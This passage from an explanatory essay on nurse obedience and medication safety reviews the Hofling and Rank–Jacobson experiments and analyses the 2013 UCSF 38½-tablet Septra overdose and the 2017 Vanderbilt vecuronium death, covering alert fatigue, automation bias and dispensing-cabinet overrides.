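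Their comments about telephone orders also make the experiment less shocking, because if doctors broke the rule every week, a telephoned order was no longer a sign that anything was wrong. Deference was normal in psychiatric nursing as well. *Nurses and subordination* is based on interviews with 15 retired mental health nurses, aged 63 to 98, about the aversion therapy they had given patients. Most recalled that their job was to carry out orders without question, and one said the reasons were the doctor's business.

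### What nurses said they would do

Hofling's team also described the situation to 21 student nurses and 12 graduate nurses at another hospital and asked what they would do. All the students and ten of the graduates said they would refuse. JoVE reports that all 33 said they would refuse, but the difference barely affects the contrast with the experiment, in which 21 of 22 nurses complied.

The questionnaire answers differed from what nurses did when telephoned, but the difference can't show how much people misjudge themselves, because the two groups were different people in different hospitals. Those who answered the questionnaire were mostly students, and no impatient doctor was pressing them. A fairer test would ask nurses what they would do, then telephone the same nurses with the order some months later.

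More recent work suggests that this optimism is common. Simply Psychology describes a 2025 study in which 414 adults read about Milgram's experiment and predicted much less obedience than he had found, especially from themselves. Telling half of them that 65% of Milgram's participants had obeyed to the end did not significantly change their predictions about themselves. Nurses asked whether they would question a wrong dose will probably say yes, and a lecture on Hofling may not make them warier of their own behaviour.

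### Valium, and colleagues to ask

In 1977, Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson published a version closer to everyday hospital practice. Their caller also ordered an overdose by telephone, but only 2 of 18 nurses prepared to give it.

| | Hofling and colleagues, 1966 | Rank and Jacobson, 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses telephoned | 22 | 18 |
| Caller | A doctor none of them had met | Used the name of a real doctor they knew |
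| Drug | Astroten, which did not exist | Valium, a familiar sedative |
| What the nurse could judge | The maximum dose on the label | The drug's effects, from experience |
| Help | Nobody on hand during the night shift | Colleagues they were free to consult |
| Ready to give the overdose | 21 (95%) | 2 (11%) |

Both samples were small, but chance would produce a gap this large less than once in a million times. The data are compatible with a true compliance rate of 77% or more in Hofling's conditions and 35% or less in Rank and Jacobson's. The gap must have come from differences between the two situations or between the nurses in them.

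Rank and Jacobson concluded that nurses who know a drug's toxic effects and can talk to each other normally will not give an overdose just because a doctor orders it. JoVE credits the chance to discuss the decision with others. Neither conclusion follows from the counts, because the caller, the drug and the access to colleagues all differed between the studies. Nurses may also have become more willing to question doctors in the eleven years between the papers.

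The change of caller is the least likely explanation. Nurses would probably have been more willing to obey a doctor they knew than a stranger, although a familiar doctor is also easier to ring back. The drug and the colleagues are more likely explanations. Hofling's nurses could see what the maximum dose was, but none of them had ever used Astroten, so they had no idea what 20 mg would do to Mr Jones. They could easily suppose that the doctor knew something they didn't. A nurse who has given Valium many times knows what too much of it does, and would find it harder to believe that the doctor had a good reason for ordering an overdose.

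Both studies measured what nurses were ready to do, and a few of Hofling's might have changed their minds at the bedside. Hofling's nurses had not consented to take part, and some were distressed to learn what they had nearly done. An ethics committee would probably not allow the same deception today without strict conditions, and later researchers have mostly used surveys, interviews and simulations.

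### When nurses question an order

The two experiments suggest that a nurse is more likely to challenge a wrong order if she knows the drug, has time to think and has someone to ask. Researchers could test these factors separately in a simulated ward by giving nurses the same overdose order and varying whether the drug is familiar, whether the doctor is in a hurry and whether a colleague is nearby. With ten nurses in each of the eight combinations, each factor would be tested by comparing 40 nurses with 40 others, which would detect a difference such as 65% against 35% about four times in five. If familiarity with the drug made no difference, Rank and Jacobson's explanation would be doubtful.

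The evidence so far is uneven. Knowledge of the drug is the most plausible factor, for the reasons above, but a nurse can also refuse because she lacks knowledge. PSNet's *Risky procedures by nurses in hospitals* (2009) summarises a questionnaire survey in which those who had encountered refusals to carry out a procedure cited a lack of expertise. Perhaps it is easier for a nurse to say she isn't trained than to say the doctor is wrong. Hofling's nurses could have given the same reason, since none of them knew the drug.

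The evidence that time matters is weaker. Dr Smith said he was in a hurry, but neither experiment compared hurried nurses with unhurried ones. *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students* (Violato, Witschen and colleagues, 2021) came closer to such a test. In it, 59 trainee respiratory therapists and paramedics assisted an actor playing a senior doctor who kept failing to get a breathing tube into a mannequin. For some of them, a second actor added distraction by playing the patient's distraught sister. The researchers asked whether the extra strain would make students less likely to speak up, but Simply Psychology reports that students under more strain challenged the doctor more often.

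The sister may have helped the students who met her. She had been told to question the doctor as well as the student, so they had already heard someone else doubt what he was doing. If so, the experiment shows the effect of having an ally more than the effect of time pressure.

Overall, 38 of the 59 students challenged the doctor directly. The researchers did not count questions or suggestions as challenges, so some of the other 21 may have voiced a doubt. But the students had practised speaking up in class about two weeks earlier, and nurses on a ward may not have practised so recently. A writing exercise meant to make students see themselves as people who speak up had no significant effect.

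Having colleagues nearby does not guarantee a challenge either. Simply Psychology describes a 2020 simulation by Delaloye and colleagues in which 48 teams tried to resuscitate a child, and an actor playing a senior doctor ordered the wrong drug for an irregular heartbeat. Exactly half of the teams followed the order. Those teams tended to challenge poorly, and the actor tended to be more domineering with them. The 50% rate comes from teams in a simulation, so it can't be compared directly with the rates for single nurses. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the presence of colleagues alone explains Rank and Jacobson's result.

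Colleagues can even make errors more likely. *Experiences of pressure to conform in postgraduate medical education* describes an experiment in which most nursing and medical students reported wrong vital signs after hearing people working with the researchers report the same wrong values. The most useful person to ask is therefore probably someone who has not yet accepted the order, such as a pharmacist.

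Nurses also need to expect a reasonable reply when they query an order, or a telephone number for queries will be of little use to them. In *A qualitative study describing nursing home nurses sensemaking*, a registered nurse said that fear of reprisal from doctors made it harder for nurses to ask for an explanation. Another had faced complaints from a hospital nurse for querying a discrepancy in an order. *South Korean Nurses' Experiences of Speaking up for Patient Safety* cites research suggesting that nurses are more resigned about speaking up than other hospital staff, including doctors.

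According to JoVE, a 1995 study by Krackow and Blass found that nurses who had defied a doctor's inappropriate order felt more personally responsible than those who had complied. That feeling may have led them to refuse, or it may have come from refusing.

### When a machine relays the order

Neither telephone experiment involved a machine, so applying their results to an order on a screen or in a robot's bag is inference. An electronic system would probably have stopped Dr Smith, because he would have had no login, Astroten would not have been on the drug menu, and a pharmacist would usually have reviewed the dose. These checks make patients safer, and it would be a mistake for a hospital to return to telephone orders to encourage debate.

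The wrong orders that get through are harder to spot. They come from a doctor who works at the hospital, they are in writing and the drug is in stock, so three of the four reasons Hofling's nurses had to refuse don't apply. The only remaining reason is the excessive dose, and about half of the nurses who complied hadn't noticed it, even with the maximum on the label. A pharmacist's approval may also reassure a nurse who does notice it. The appearance of having been checked should therefore raise compliance, probably more than any other difference between the machine and the telephone. The nurse in the 2013 San Francisco overdose faced an order of this kind.

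A written order also protects the nurse who follows it. Interviewees in *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe* described a doctor who gave a spoken order and would not admit to it after the patient's blood pressure fell. Some nurses said they no longer accept spoken orders. A doctor can't deny having given an electronic order, which is fairer to nurses but removes one of their reasons for hesitating.

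When a robot delivers the medicine, there is no doctor on the telephone, which could make a nurse either more or less likely to give the dose. A nurse on the telephone can ask "Did you say 20?" before hanging up, but a nurse with a bag from a robot has to make a separate call, so challenges should be rarer. However, the nurse can also leave a tablet in its bag without having to argue with an impatient doctor. The most likely result is fewer questions and somewhat more silent refusals. Hospitals could check this by comparing how often nurses query orders with how often they leave doses ungiven without recording a reason.

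The machine's lack of rank should make nurses less likely to comply. In *Meta-Milgram* (2014), Haslam, Loughnan and Perry pooled 21 versions of Milgram's experiment, with 740 participants, and found that obedience depended partly on the experimenter's legitimacy and his distance from the participant. A machine can't get annoyed when a nurse refuses, and it can't take the blame. According to W. W. Norton's textbook, an offer to take responsibility reassures people only if they accept the person making it as a legitimate authority. Dr Smith's promise to sign the form would therefore reassure a nurse very little if it came from a medicine cabinet.

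This should matter most for messages that the machine generates itself, such as a reminder that a dose is overdue. A relayed order still has the doctor's name on it, so the nurse may treat it as the doctor's and hardly think about the machine. Nurses would probably be more likely to follow a wrong order relayed by a machine than the same order telephoned by a doctor they knew, but less likely to follow an instruction that came only from the machine. A simulation could test this by showing nurses the same overdose of a familiar drug, either under a doctor's name or as the system's own recommendation, with and without a pharmacist's approval. If the approval made the biggest difference, hospitals should show nurses what the pharmacist checked.

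## The 38½-tablet overdose at a San Francisco hospital, 2013

A wrong order that appears to have passed every check can reach the patient. In July 2013, the children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) gave a 16-year-old boy 38½ tablets of an antibiotic instead of one. A doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse each had a chance to stop the overdose.

The fullest account comes from Robert Wachter, a senior UCSF physician who interviewed the staff involved and built his book *The Digital Doctor* around the case. Wachter calls the boy Pablo Garcia. He had NEMO syndrome, a rare genetic disease that causes frequent infections. The hospital admitted him on 26 July for a routine colonoscopy, according to O'Reilly's *The Error*, a chapter of the book. At home he took one tablet of Septra, a common antibiotic, twice a day. In the Lean Blog interview *Bob Wachter on The Digital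 Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare* (2015), Wachter says everybody knew this was the boy's dose.

### How one tablet became 38½

Doctors usually order children's medicines in milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and Therapeutic Research Center's *Keeping Pediatric Patients Safe* recommends this as a safeguard. AHRQ's *Weighty Mistake* describes how a computer can do the arithmetic. The program multiplies the recommended daily dose by the child's weight, divides the result into single doses, and rounds each one to an amount a nurse can measure or a fraction of a tablet that will break cleanly.

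Pablo weighed about 38.6 kg. The hospital's current guideline for Septra is 5 mg of trimethoprim, one of the drug's two ingredients, per kilogram of body weight. If his doctor, a trainee paediatrician, used the same figure, the dose came to 193 mg. A tablet contained 160 mg, so a pharmacist asked the doctor to change the order to that amount.

Patricia Salber (2015) explains in *Hope, hype and harm at the dawn of medicine’s computer age* that the hospital had configured the ordering program to keep whichever unit the doctor had used last. So when the doctor typed 160, meaning milligrams, the program recorded 160 milligrams per kilogram.

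| Order | Calculation | Dose | Tablets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable first order | 5 mg/kg × 38.6 kg | 193 mg | 1.2 |
| What the pharmacist asked for | 160 mg | 160 mg | 1 |
| What the program recorded | 160 mg/kg × 38.6 kg | 6,176 mg | 38.6, or 38½ to the nearest half |

Each tablet also contained 160 mg, so Pablo got about one tablet for every kilogram he weighed. A correction of 33 mg had led to an overdose of about 6,000 mg.

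The order had the right number, 160, but the wrong unit. This was harder to notice than a wrong number, because anyone who glanced at the order to check that it now said 160 would have seen that it did. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, incorrectly attributes the overdose to one wrong number typed into a single field.

The doctor would not have needed to retype anything if the program had rounded 193 mg to one tablet and asked her to confirm it. Ordering by weight was reasonable, and so was asking for a whole tablet. The danger came from entering a total dose in a field still set to milligrams per kilogram.

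### Two alerts that staff dismissed

The program warned the doctor about the dose, but she dismissed the warning. She had taken the required ten hours of computer training and had used the same system at medical school. According to O'Reilly's *The Doctor*, another chapter of the book, alerts constantly annoyed her, and even giving a feverish child Tylenol every four hours set one off.

This is alert fatigue, the tendency to stop reading warnings because so few of them matter. Wachter has said the program made it worse because it could not distinguish a serious error from a slight one, according to *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (2015), the Association of Health Care Journalists' report on one of his talks. A warning about 38 tablets too many therefore did not stand out from one about a trivial excess.

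The doctor saw one more alert on a routine medicine, just after a pharmacist had told her what to enter. She probably thought the alert was mistaken or unimportant. Reading it properly might have taken half a minute, but to be sure of catching this one, she would have had to read all the others just as carefully.

The order then went to the pharmacist, who dismissed the alert too. O'Reilly's *The Pharmacist* describes him working in a small pharmacy on the seventh floor, where he had to approve every medicine order for the children's wards before it could reach a nurse. Wachter told Lean Blog that the pharmacist shared a space the size of a Winnebago motor home with three other pharmacists, and that alerts were coming up on every other medicine.

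Accounts of what the pharmacist was thinking differ. Wachter said in his talk that the staff saw what they expected to see, which makes sense if this pharmacist had asked for 160 and then received an order with 160 in it. Mark Graban, who interviewed Wachter for Lean Blog, recalled from the book that the pharmacist knew the doctor was good and assumed there was a new protocol. If so, he had noticed the strange dose and explained it away, and a clearer alert might not have helped. The first version fits better with Wachter's statement that the pharmacist ignored the alert.

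To challenge the order, the pharmacist would have had to contact a doctor he had probably just asked to redo it, while more orders waited. Either of them could have caught the error by reading the dose, without having to defy anyone.

### What the robot contributed

The approved order went to a packing robot that UCSF had installed in 2010 for $7 million. The technology writer Nicholas Carr quotes Wachter's description of the robot on his blog, Rough Type. The robot worked much like the one in Rotterdam, and a van took the rings of barcoded packets to locked cabinets on the wards. Pablo's single dose filled about half a dozen rings.

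Wachter told Lean Blog that in the past, a pharmacy technician would have started pouring tablets from a big jar and, about halfway through, would probably have tapped the pharmacist on the shoulder to ask what was going on. Skeptical Scalpel, a surgeon who wrote about the case in *The downsides of automating health care* (2015), also thinks a pharmacist counting out the tablets would probably have questioned them.

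This is plausible, because counting to 38 takes long enough to make someone wonder why, but people don't always stop. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research, published the case of a nurse who misread an order for 800 mg of phenytoin, an anti-seizure drug, as 8,000 mg. The drug came in 250 mg vials, so she used 32 of them instead of four, and the patient died within minutes. She did not reread the order even while handling eight times as many vials as it required. But unlike a technician filling Pablo's order, she had no one else there to ask.

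The hospital had also stopped checking the robot's work because, the pharmacist told Wachter, the robot had cost so much and was so accurate. It did pack exactly what the order specified. Technicians still handled the rings, but only to sort them by location and put them in bins. Someone may well have held half a dozen rings for one boy with no reason to think about the dose.

The robot contributed to the overdose by replacing the one pharmacy job in which a person would have had to count the tablets. The hospital then removed the check that might have made up for that. The robot did not create the overdose or hide any warning. Restoring hand-packing would bring back other mistakes. It would be better for the robot's software to hold any single dose of more than, say, ten tablets until a pharmacist has looked at it. Few medicines need so many, so this would add little work.

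### The nurse who thought it was odd

The nurse who gave Pablo the tablets was in her mid-twenties. She had been at UCSF for about ten months, in her first job after nursing school, according to O'Reilly's *The Nurse*. She usually worked in paediatric intensive care, but that evening she was "floating", filling in on a ward she did not know.

The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016) reports that the dose seemed like a lot to the nurse and that she thought of checking with the head nurse, who was busy. She wondered whether Pablo was in a research programme. She knew that a doctor and a pharmacist had already handled the order, and she expected the barcode scan to settle any doubt.

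When she scanned the first tablet, the computer showed that she still needed 38 more. Unlike the Rotterdam scanner, the one at UCSF checked the number of tablets against the order, so it confirmed the mistaken dose. In Wachter's words, the barcode is used at this stage to "defend the order".

The nurse later told him that she had known it was weird but that the system kept giving her signals that it was right. Her reasoning would usually have been sound, because most orders approved by a doctor and a pharmacist are correct. She was misled because the signals were not independent. Suppose three separate checks each miss one error in ten. If they are independent, one error in 1,000 gets past all three. If the second and third only confirm that the medicine matches what the first has passed, one in ten gets through. The robot's packets and the barcode scan both repeated the order, so they added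 nothing to the doctor's and pharmacist's approval, and neither the doctor nor the pharmacist had noticed the dose.

To challenge the order, the nurse would have had to interrupt a busy senior colleague on an unfamiliar ward about something that might have been normal. According to Wachter, she did not want to look dumb and did not feel she had permission to stop the process. These concerns were small compared with a child's life, but she was weighing them against what she thought was a small chance that the order was wrong.

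Almost anyone the nurse asked could have helped. Even the doctor and the pharmacist, who had both approved the order, would probably have caught the mistake if she had asked "Did you mean 38 tablets?", because neither had realised that the order meant 38½ tablets.

By the time the nurse gave the tablets, she had persuaded herself that the dose was probably right, so she does not seem to have been obeying in the strict sense. She resembles the nurses in Hofling's experiment who noticed the overdose and trusted the doctor, except that she also relied on a scanner for reassurance.

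### The patient who knew his usual dose

Pablo had taken Septra for a long time, so he and his mother knew better than anyone on the ward how many tablets he normally took. He had never been given so many at once.

The patient had a reason to accept the tablets, however, because his mother had told him he would probably have to take a lot of pills before the procedure, Salber reports. According to Graban, the nurse asked him about the tablets and he said he didn't know. Each may then have taken the other's calm as a sign that nothing was wrong.

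The nurse unwrapped the tablets, which half filled a cup, and the 16-year-old swallowed them all. His mother had prepared him for exactly this, and to refuse he would have had to tell a nurse that the hospital had made a mistake. The nurse told Wachter that she had thought what a good kid he was to take them, and then she started crying.

A more specific question, such as "How many of these do you take at home?", might have worked better, because he could have answered "one" without accusing anybody. Hospitals could put that question on the screen whenever an order for a long-term medicine differs greatly from the patient's usual dose.

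Some hours later Pablo became anxious and mildly confused, with tingling so strong that he felt "numb all over" (The Hospitalist, *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare*, 2016). He then had a grand mal seizure, a convulsion of the whole body, and stopped breathing. He spent about an extra week in intensive care and recovered.

### Automation bias or a badly designed screen?

Wachter told The World that people defer to technology because they have become "so used to it being righter than we are". In his book, he calls this automation bias. Carr reads the case the same way, arguing that the sealed, barcoded packets almost guaranteed that the nurse would reject her own doubts.

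Other evidence supports this account of the nurse. Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP's Grissinger on Overreliance on Technology* (2019) describes a nurse who trusted a dispensing cabinet's display over a handwritten entry in the patient's record, and who checked only after giving a high dose of insulin. It also cites research by Kate Goddard and colleagues in which clinicians abandoned their own correct decisions and followed wrong advice. "Guaranteed" is still too strong a word for Pablo's nurse, who came close to asking.

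But automation bias does not explain the two earlier failures. The computer correctly warned the doctor and the pharmacist, but they trusted their own expectation that the order was fine and ignored the warning. Telling staff to be more sceptical of computers might have helped the nurse, but it would have given the doctor and the pharmacist another reason to click past the alert.

The main alternative explanation is that the ordering screen was to blame. Salber writes that the problem was how the hospital's software handled children's orders, though she also faults the staff for relying on the computer more than on common sense. A commenter on Carr's post first blamed the nurse and the doctor, then decided the software designers were mostly to blame because they had left out a simple check of the dose against the patient's size. Kendall Rogers, a hospital physician quoted in The Hospitalist,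 says that doctors had too little say in the design of such systems.

Problems like those in Pablo's case appear to be common. Contemporary Pediatrics describes a study of reports of medication errors in children, in which poor usability of the electronic record contributed to the error in 36% of the reports. The most frequent errors were wrong doses, usually overdoses. The figure covers only errors that someone noticed and reported, and poor usability can contribute to an error without being its main cause.

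Thimbleby, Lewis and Williams (2015), in *Making healthcare safer by understanding, designing and buying better IT*, point out that people tend to blame the user of a device without asking whether the device worked properly. Wachter avoids blaming individuals, but his emphasis risks a milder version of the same mistake. He calls the slip over units a glitch that is going to happen, and says the failure of the later safeguards is more interesting. That may be so, but the slip was also the easiest part to prevent. A program that went back to milligrams for a new total dose, or asked the doctor to choose the unit each time, would probably have prevented the overdose without requiring anyone to be more alert or braver.

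According to Skeptical Scalpel's summary, the hospital's investigators found several causes: an over-complex ordering program, a nurse on an unfamiliar floor, a busy pharmacy prone to distractions, alert fatigue, and a culture that may have discouraged staff from questioning authority or the computer. Removing any one of these might have prevented the overdose, so looking for a single cause is of limited use.

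The interface is the stronger candidate for the main cause, because it turned a correct number into an overdose and then gave a warning that looked like all the others. Automation bias is a good explanation of why the nurse didn't stop the overdose. Staffing weakened every check, since the pharmacist was overloaded, the head nurse was busy and the nurse was working away from colleagues she knew.

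Usage logs could change this view by showing how long each alert in Pablo's case stayed open. If the pharmacist closed his in a second, he almost certainly hadn't read it, but if he left it open for a minute, Graban's version would become more believable. *Comprehensive Analysis of a Medication Dosing Error Related to CPOE* (Horsky, Kuperman and Patel, 2005) used logs, interviews with the clinicians and an inspection of the screens to reconstruct an earlier dosing error with potassium chloride, which a doctor had ordered by computer.

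### Dose limits and fewer alerts

UCSF fired nobody. It decided to discuss the case openly because it had learned that other hospitals were having similar problems. The staff, Pablo and his mother agreed to let Wachter tell the story. This openness probably helped other hospitals more than punishing the nurse would have, since punishment would have given the next nurse who made such a mistake a reason to hide it.

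UCSF Benioff Children's Hospitals' *Antimicrobial Dosing Guideline for Infants and Children > 1 Month of Age* (2025) also sets a maximum of 160 mg of Septra for mild to moderate infections and 320 mg by mouth for severe ones. Pablo's dose was about 19 times the higher limit. But the guideline is a reference for prescribers and does not cover how the ordering program responds when someone enters a higher dose. In 2013 everyone already knew the right dose, so a printed limit alone would not have helped.

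A maximum-dose stop would have blocked the order, because unlike an alert, it does not let the doctor click past it. Staff can override even an accurate warning about a dangerous dose. CRICO's *10 fold Dose Error Transferred with Patient Death Results* (2011) describes a rehabilitation facility where the pharmacist got a warning that an order for digoxin, a heart drug, exceeded the daily maximum. The order was for 625 micrograms when it should have been 62. The facility's policy was to call the doctor, but the pharmacist overrode the warning without calling. A stop that the pharmacist could lift only after speaking to the doctor would have required that call.

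The limit has to be high enough not to block treatment. A stop at 160 mg of Septra would hold up the larger doses that children with severe infections need, and staff would soon look for ways around it. A stop at 640 mg, twice the highest oral dose in UCSF's guideline, would still have caught Pablo's order, which was nearly ten times that amount. It would also catch the same unit mix-up in any child heavier than 4 kg.

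That limit would miss some serious errors in small children. A 10 kg child should get 50 mg, and a tenfold overdose of 500 mg would pass. The program also needs a limit by weight. At 10 mg per kilogram, twice the usual dose, it would stop this child's dose at 100 mg. Neither limit would work if the child's recorded weight were badly wrong, so someone has to keep the weight up to date.

Stops suit extreme doses, where a mistake is by far the most likely explanation. Alerts are still useful for ordinary risks if there are few enough. Suppose a doctor sees 50 alerts a day and one in 500 points to a real danger. If she reads each for 20 seconds, she spends almost 17 minutes a day on alerts and finds a real danger about once every ten days. If the hospital removes 40 of the least useful alerts and keeps all the important ones, she spends just over three minutes a day and finds just as many dangers.

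The same example shows why the share of alerts that staff dismiss is a poor measure of safety. A doctor who dismissed all 500 would have been right 499 times, and her one mistake could have killed someone. A more useful measure would be how often an order goes ahead unchanged after an alert about a dose several times the normal maximum. Hospitals could then replace the alerts that staff wrongly dismiss with stops, and drop the ones that staff are nearly always right to dismiss.

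The weaknesses around the computer also remain. CLOSLER, a medical site, cites 2025 reports from the safety organisation ECRI that list worsening working conditions in pharmacies and the dismissal of patients' concerns among the top threats to patients. MDLinx's *Child dies from overdose due to medical error* describes another case, in which a doctor, a hospital pharmacist and nurses all missed a child's fatal overdose.

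Dose limits don't catch a wrong dose that would be ordinary for another patient, like the mistaken 20 mg in the earlier example. Someone has to question it, and hospitals can make that easier by showing the nurse the patient's usual dose next to the new one, with the reason for the change. In Pablo's case, the screen would have shown one tablet next to 38½, with no reason given for the increase.

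## The Vanderbilt death of 2017 and the risk in bypassing a dispensing cabinet

The boy in San Francisco would have been safe if anyone had refused the dose. Four years later, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville did overrule a machine, and the patient died. The nurse, RaDonda Vaught, went to a dispensing cabinet for Versed, a sedative, but took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. The patient, Charlene Murphey, was 75 and recovering from a brain bleed.

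Hospitals and cabinet makers call the function Vaught used an override. It only makes the cabinet release something, so staff can use it to bypass the cabinet but not to refuse what it dispenses.

### Two letters and a longer list

Murphey was due for a PET scan on 26 December 2017 and asked for something to calm her because she was claustrophobic. Nurses in the radiology department declined to give the sedative. A technician later told federal inspectors that those nurses thought Murphey would need monitoring afterwards, but that Murphey's own nurse said monitoring was not needed. Murphey's nurse could not leave the ward and asked Vaught, who was helping wherever she was needed that day, to give it.

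| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14:47 | A doctor's order for Versed entered the system |
| 14:49 | A pharmacist approved it, so the cabinet could release it |
| 14:59 | Vaught took vecuronium from the cabinet |
| Not recorded | Vaught injected it in radiology, about five minutes away |
| 15:29 | The hospital called its emergency team to radiology |
| 01:07 next day | Murphey died |

Vaught first typed "VE" under Murphey's name and did not find Versed. According to KFF Health News' *In Nurse’s Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears ‘Heavy’ Responsibility for Patient Death*, she did not realise she should have been looking for the drug's generic name, midazolam. She then used the override, which opened a much longer list of drugs, and typed "VE" again. Vecuronium came up, and she chose it. She was talking to a new nurse she was training.

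She missed several warnings. The screen showed that the drug was not on Murphey's list, and a red box stated that overrides were for urgent orders. Vecuronium is a powder and Versed is a liquid, so she had to turn the vial round to read the mixing instructions, but she did not read the name on the front. Prosecutors argued, in documents cited by Daily Nurse, that she must have looked directly at the cap, which read "Warning: Paralyzing Agent", when she put the needle in. She had also written "Versed" on the bag that held the vial.

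A barcode scan at the bedside would have caught the mix-up. But Vanderbilt had not yet extended scanning to radiology, and Vaught's lawyer told the jury that the floor had no scanner, NewsChannel 5 reported. Vaught left after the injection. The technicians could see Murphey on a camera, but the picture was not sharp enough to show whether she was breathing.

There was no need to rush. A PET scan cannot start until the injected tracer has circulated for an hour, and the technician recalled that about 30 minutes of that hour remained. Vaught could probably have telephoned the pharmacy without delaying the scan, although radiology had talked of sending Murphey back to her ward if nobody came.

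### The verdict

Vaught told the doctors about her mistake that afternoon and entered it in the hospital's reporting system. Vanderbilt fired her, did not report the error to regulators though the law required it to, and told the medical examiner that Murphey had died of natural causes. An anonymous tip brought in federal inspectors ten months after the death.

On 25 March 2022 a jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, but acquitted her of the more serious charge of reckless homicide (KFF Health News, *Nurse Convicted of Neglect and Negligent Homicide for Fatal Drug Error*, 2022). She faced up to eight years in prison (KFF Health News, *No Prison Time for Tennessee Nurse Convicted of Fatal Drug Error*), but in May a judge gave her three years of probation (AP, *Ex-nurse sentenced to probation in patient medication death*). The sentence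 included judicial diversion, which could lead to the dismissal of her conviction if she completed probation successfully (Boston 25 News, 2022). She had already lost her nursing licence.

The medical examiner attributed Murphey's death to vecuronium but testified that a small dose might not have been lethal. Nobody could establish how much she received, so there was some doubt about the cause of death.

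### A careless nurse or a routine shortcut?

Prosecutors compared Vaught to a drunk driver and treated the override as reckless. In their view, the cabinet worked as intended and she ignored repeated warnings. Vaught had told the state nursing board that she had become "complacent" and "distracted".

She argued in her defence that overrides had become normal. Vanderbilt was replacing its electronic records system in 2017, and she said that orders were slow to reach the cabinets and that the hospital had told nurses to use overrides to get round the delays. She told the board that nurses could not get even a bag of fluids without an override. Becker's Hospital Review reports her claim that caring for Murphey had taken at least 20 overrides in three days. A former colleague, called by the prosecution, confirmed that nurses had faced delays at the cabinets in late 2017 and could use overrides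 to get past them. An investigator also testified that the state health department thought Vanderbilt bore a "heavy burden of responsibility". Vanderbilt's medication safety officer replied that the hospital had fixed the cabinets' technical problems weeks before the death.

The inspectors' timeline doesn't fully support either side. The pharmacist had approved Versed ten minutes before Vaught took the vecuronium, so it's more likely that she couldn't find Versed because she searched for the brand name than because the order was late. But a nurse who has spent weeks overriding the cabinet because of late orders would naturally assume that a missing drug was another late order, even if the hospital had fixed the fault by then.

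The defence therefore explains well why Vaught used the override, and the prosecution made too much of it. But routine overrides do not explain why she failed to read the vial or left the patient alone. Those were serious lapses, and the hospital had nothing in place to catch them. Vanderbilt's override records for December 2017 could show whether Vaught was following common practice, with nurses still overriding the cabinets for ordinary drugs many times a day. Her choice looks worse if they had nearly stopped once the fault was fixed.

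The American Nurses Association said the verdict set a dangerous precedent by criminalising the honest reporting of mistakes. Vaught's prompt admission allowed the hospital to learn what had happened. Kentucky responded to the case with a 2024 law that gives healthcare workers immunity for mistakes on the job, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Nurse convicted in patient's death* (2026).

### Why a bypass is usually riskier than a refusal

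Bypassing the cabinet is harder to undo than refusing a dose. After a refusal, the drug is still in the drawer and someone can give it twenty minutes later, but a bypass usually ends with the patient receiving the drug, and nobody can take back an injection. A bypass also removes a person from the decision, whereas a refusal tends to bring one in, because somebody will ask why the patient has not had the medicine.

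While Vaught was searching under Murphey's name, the only wrong drugs she could pick were others that a doctor had ordered for Murphey. The override let her choose from the stock of an intensive care unit. The pharmacist's approval of Versed still stood, but it no longer limited what she could take from the cabinet.

In Schneider's figures, pharmacists caught three errors per 1,000 prescriptions. If each would have done serious harm, skipping their review would make sense only when waiting carries a risk of serious harm above roughly 0.3%. Most errors are less serious, which lowers the threshold, but the longer list of drugs adds another danger, which raises it. The exact figure hardly matters in clear cases. Waiting a few minutes for a sedative before a scan carries almost no risk, but a patient who has stopped breathing after too much morphine may die without the antidote.

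Nurses should sometimes bypass the cabinet at once. An antidote may be in the drawer with no order yet in the system, or the link that carries orders to the cabinet may have failed. After the death, Vanderbilt took vecuronium off the list of drugs that nurses could get by override. It left a similar drug, rocuronium, on the list because doctors need a paralysing drug quickly when they put a breathing tube into a patient in an emergency. When the inspectors visited in November 2018, a pharmacist typed "RO" and the drawer opened. The hospital argued that delay would be the greater danger, which is reasonable for intensive care. But it could have kept the drug available and still required more than two letters.

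Refusing to give a medicine can also kill. A patient with a severe infection who misses an antibiotic gets worse by the hour, and so does a diabetic who goes without insulin. A nurse who refuses to give such a dose needs to call the prescriber immediately, because refusing is safer only for a short time.

The radiology nurses' refusal also went wrong. They were right that Murphey needed monitoring, but refusing only moved the job to Vaught, who had never been to the PET scanner before and did not stay. If they had told her their reason, or written it in the record, she might have stayed and could then have seen that Murphey had stopped breathing.

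After the inspection, Vanderbilt concentrated on this gap. In the *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018), published by CMS, the federal agency that inspects hospitals, Vanderbilt promised to monitor patients after giving them drugs that can slow breathing and to keep a staff member with anyone who needs continuous monitoring.

### What the cabinets prevent

The Vanderbilt case is not a reason for hospitals to get rid of cabinets. Jung, Walsh and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, reviewed 54 studies of them. The most impressive result came from a French geriatric ward that combined a cabinet with a dispensing robot. Dose errors fell by 79.1% and wrong-drug errors fell by 93.7%. The study compared the same ward before and after, so other changes may have helped.

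Other results in the review are weaker. In a British mental health hospital, errors fell after cabinets arrived, but the drop was not statistically significant. Nurses needed 2.37 minutes per dose instead of 2.94, which saved each ward about an hour a day that nurses could spend on checking. A French study comparing cabinets with open shelves recorded nine errors caused by storage on the shelves and none with the cabinets, but the cabinets had more computer-related problems.

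*Reducing Medication Errors by Adopting Automatic Dispensing Cabinets in Critical Care Units* gives a better idea of which errors the cabinets prevent. Staff recorded eight dispensing errors before the cabinets and none afterwards, with more than 200,000 doses dispensed in each period. Chance alone would produce such a drop less than 1% of the time. Errors in giving the drugs rose from 17 to 22, which could easily be chance. Both totals are probably far too low. They amount to about one error per 1,000 doses given, while observers in Rotterdam saw errors in more than 15% of doses even with a robot and scanners.

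Cabinets therefore seem good at preventing mistakes in picking and storing drugs, but of little help once the nurse has taken the drug out. Much of their protection against picking mistakes depends on limiting the nurse to the patient's own drugs, and an override removes that limit. Jung and colleagues also found warnings in the literature about frequent overrides outside emergencies.

### How often staff use the override

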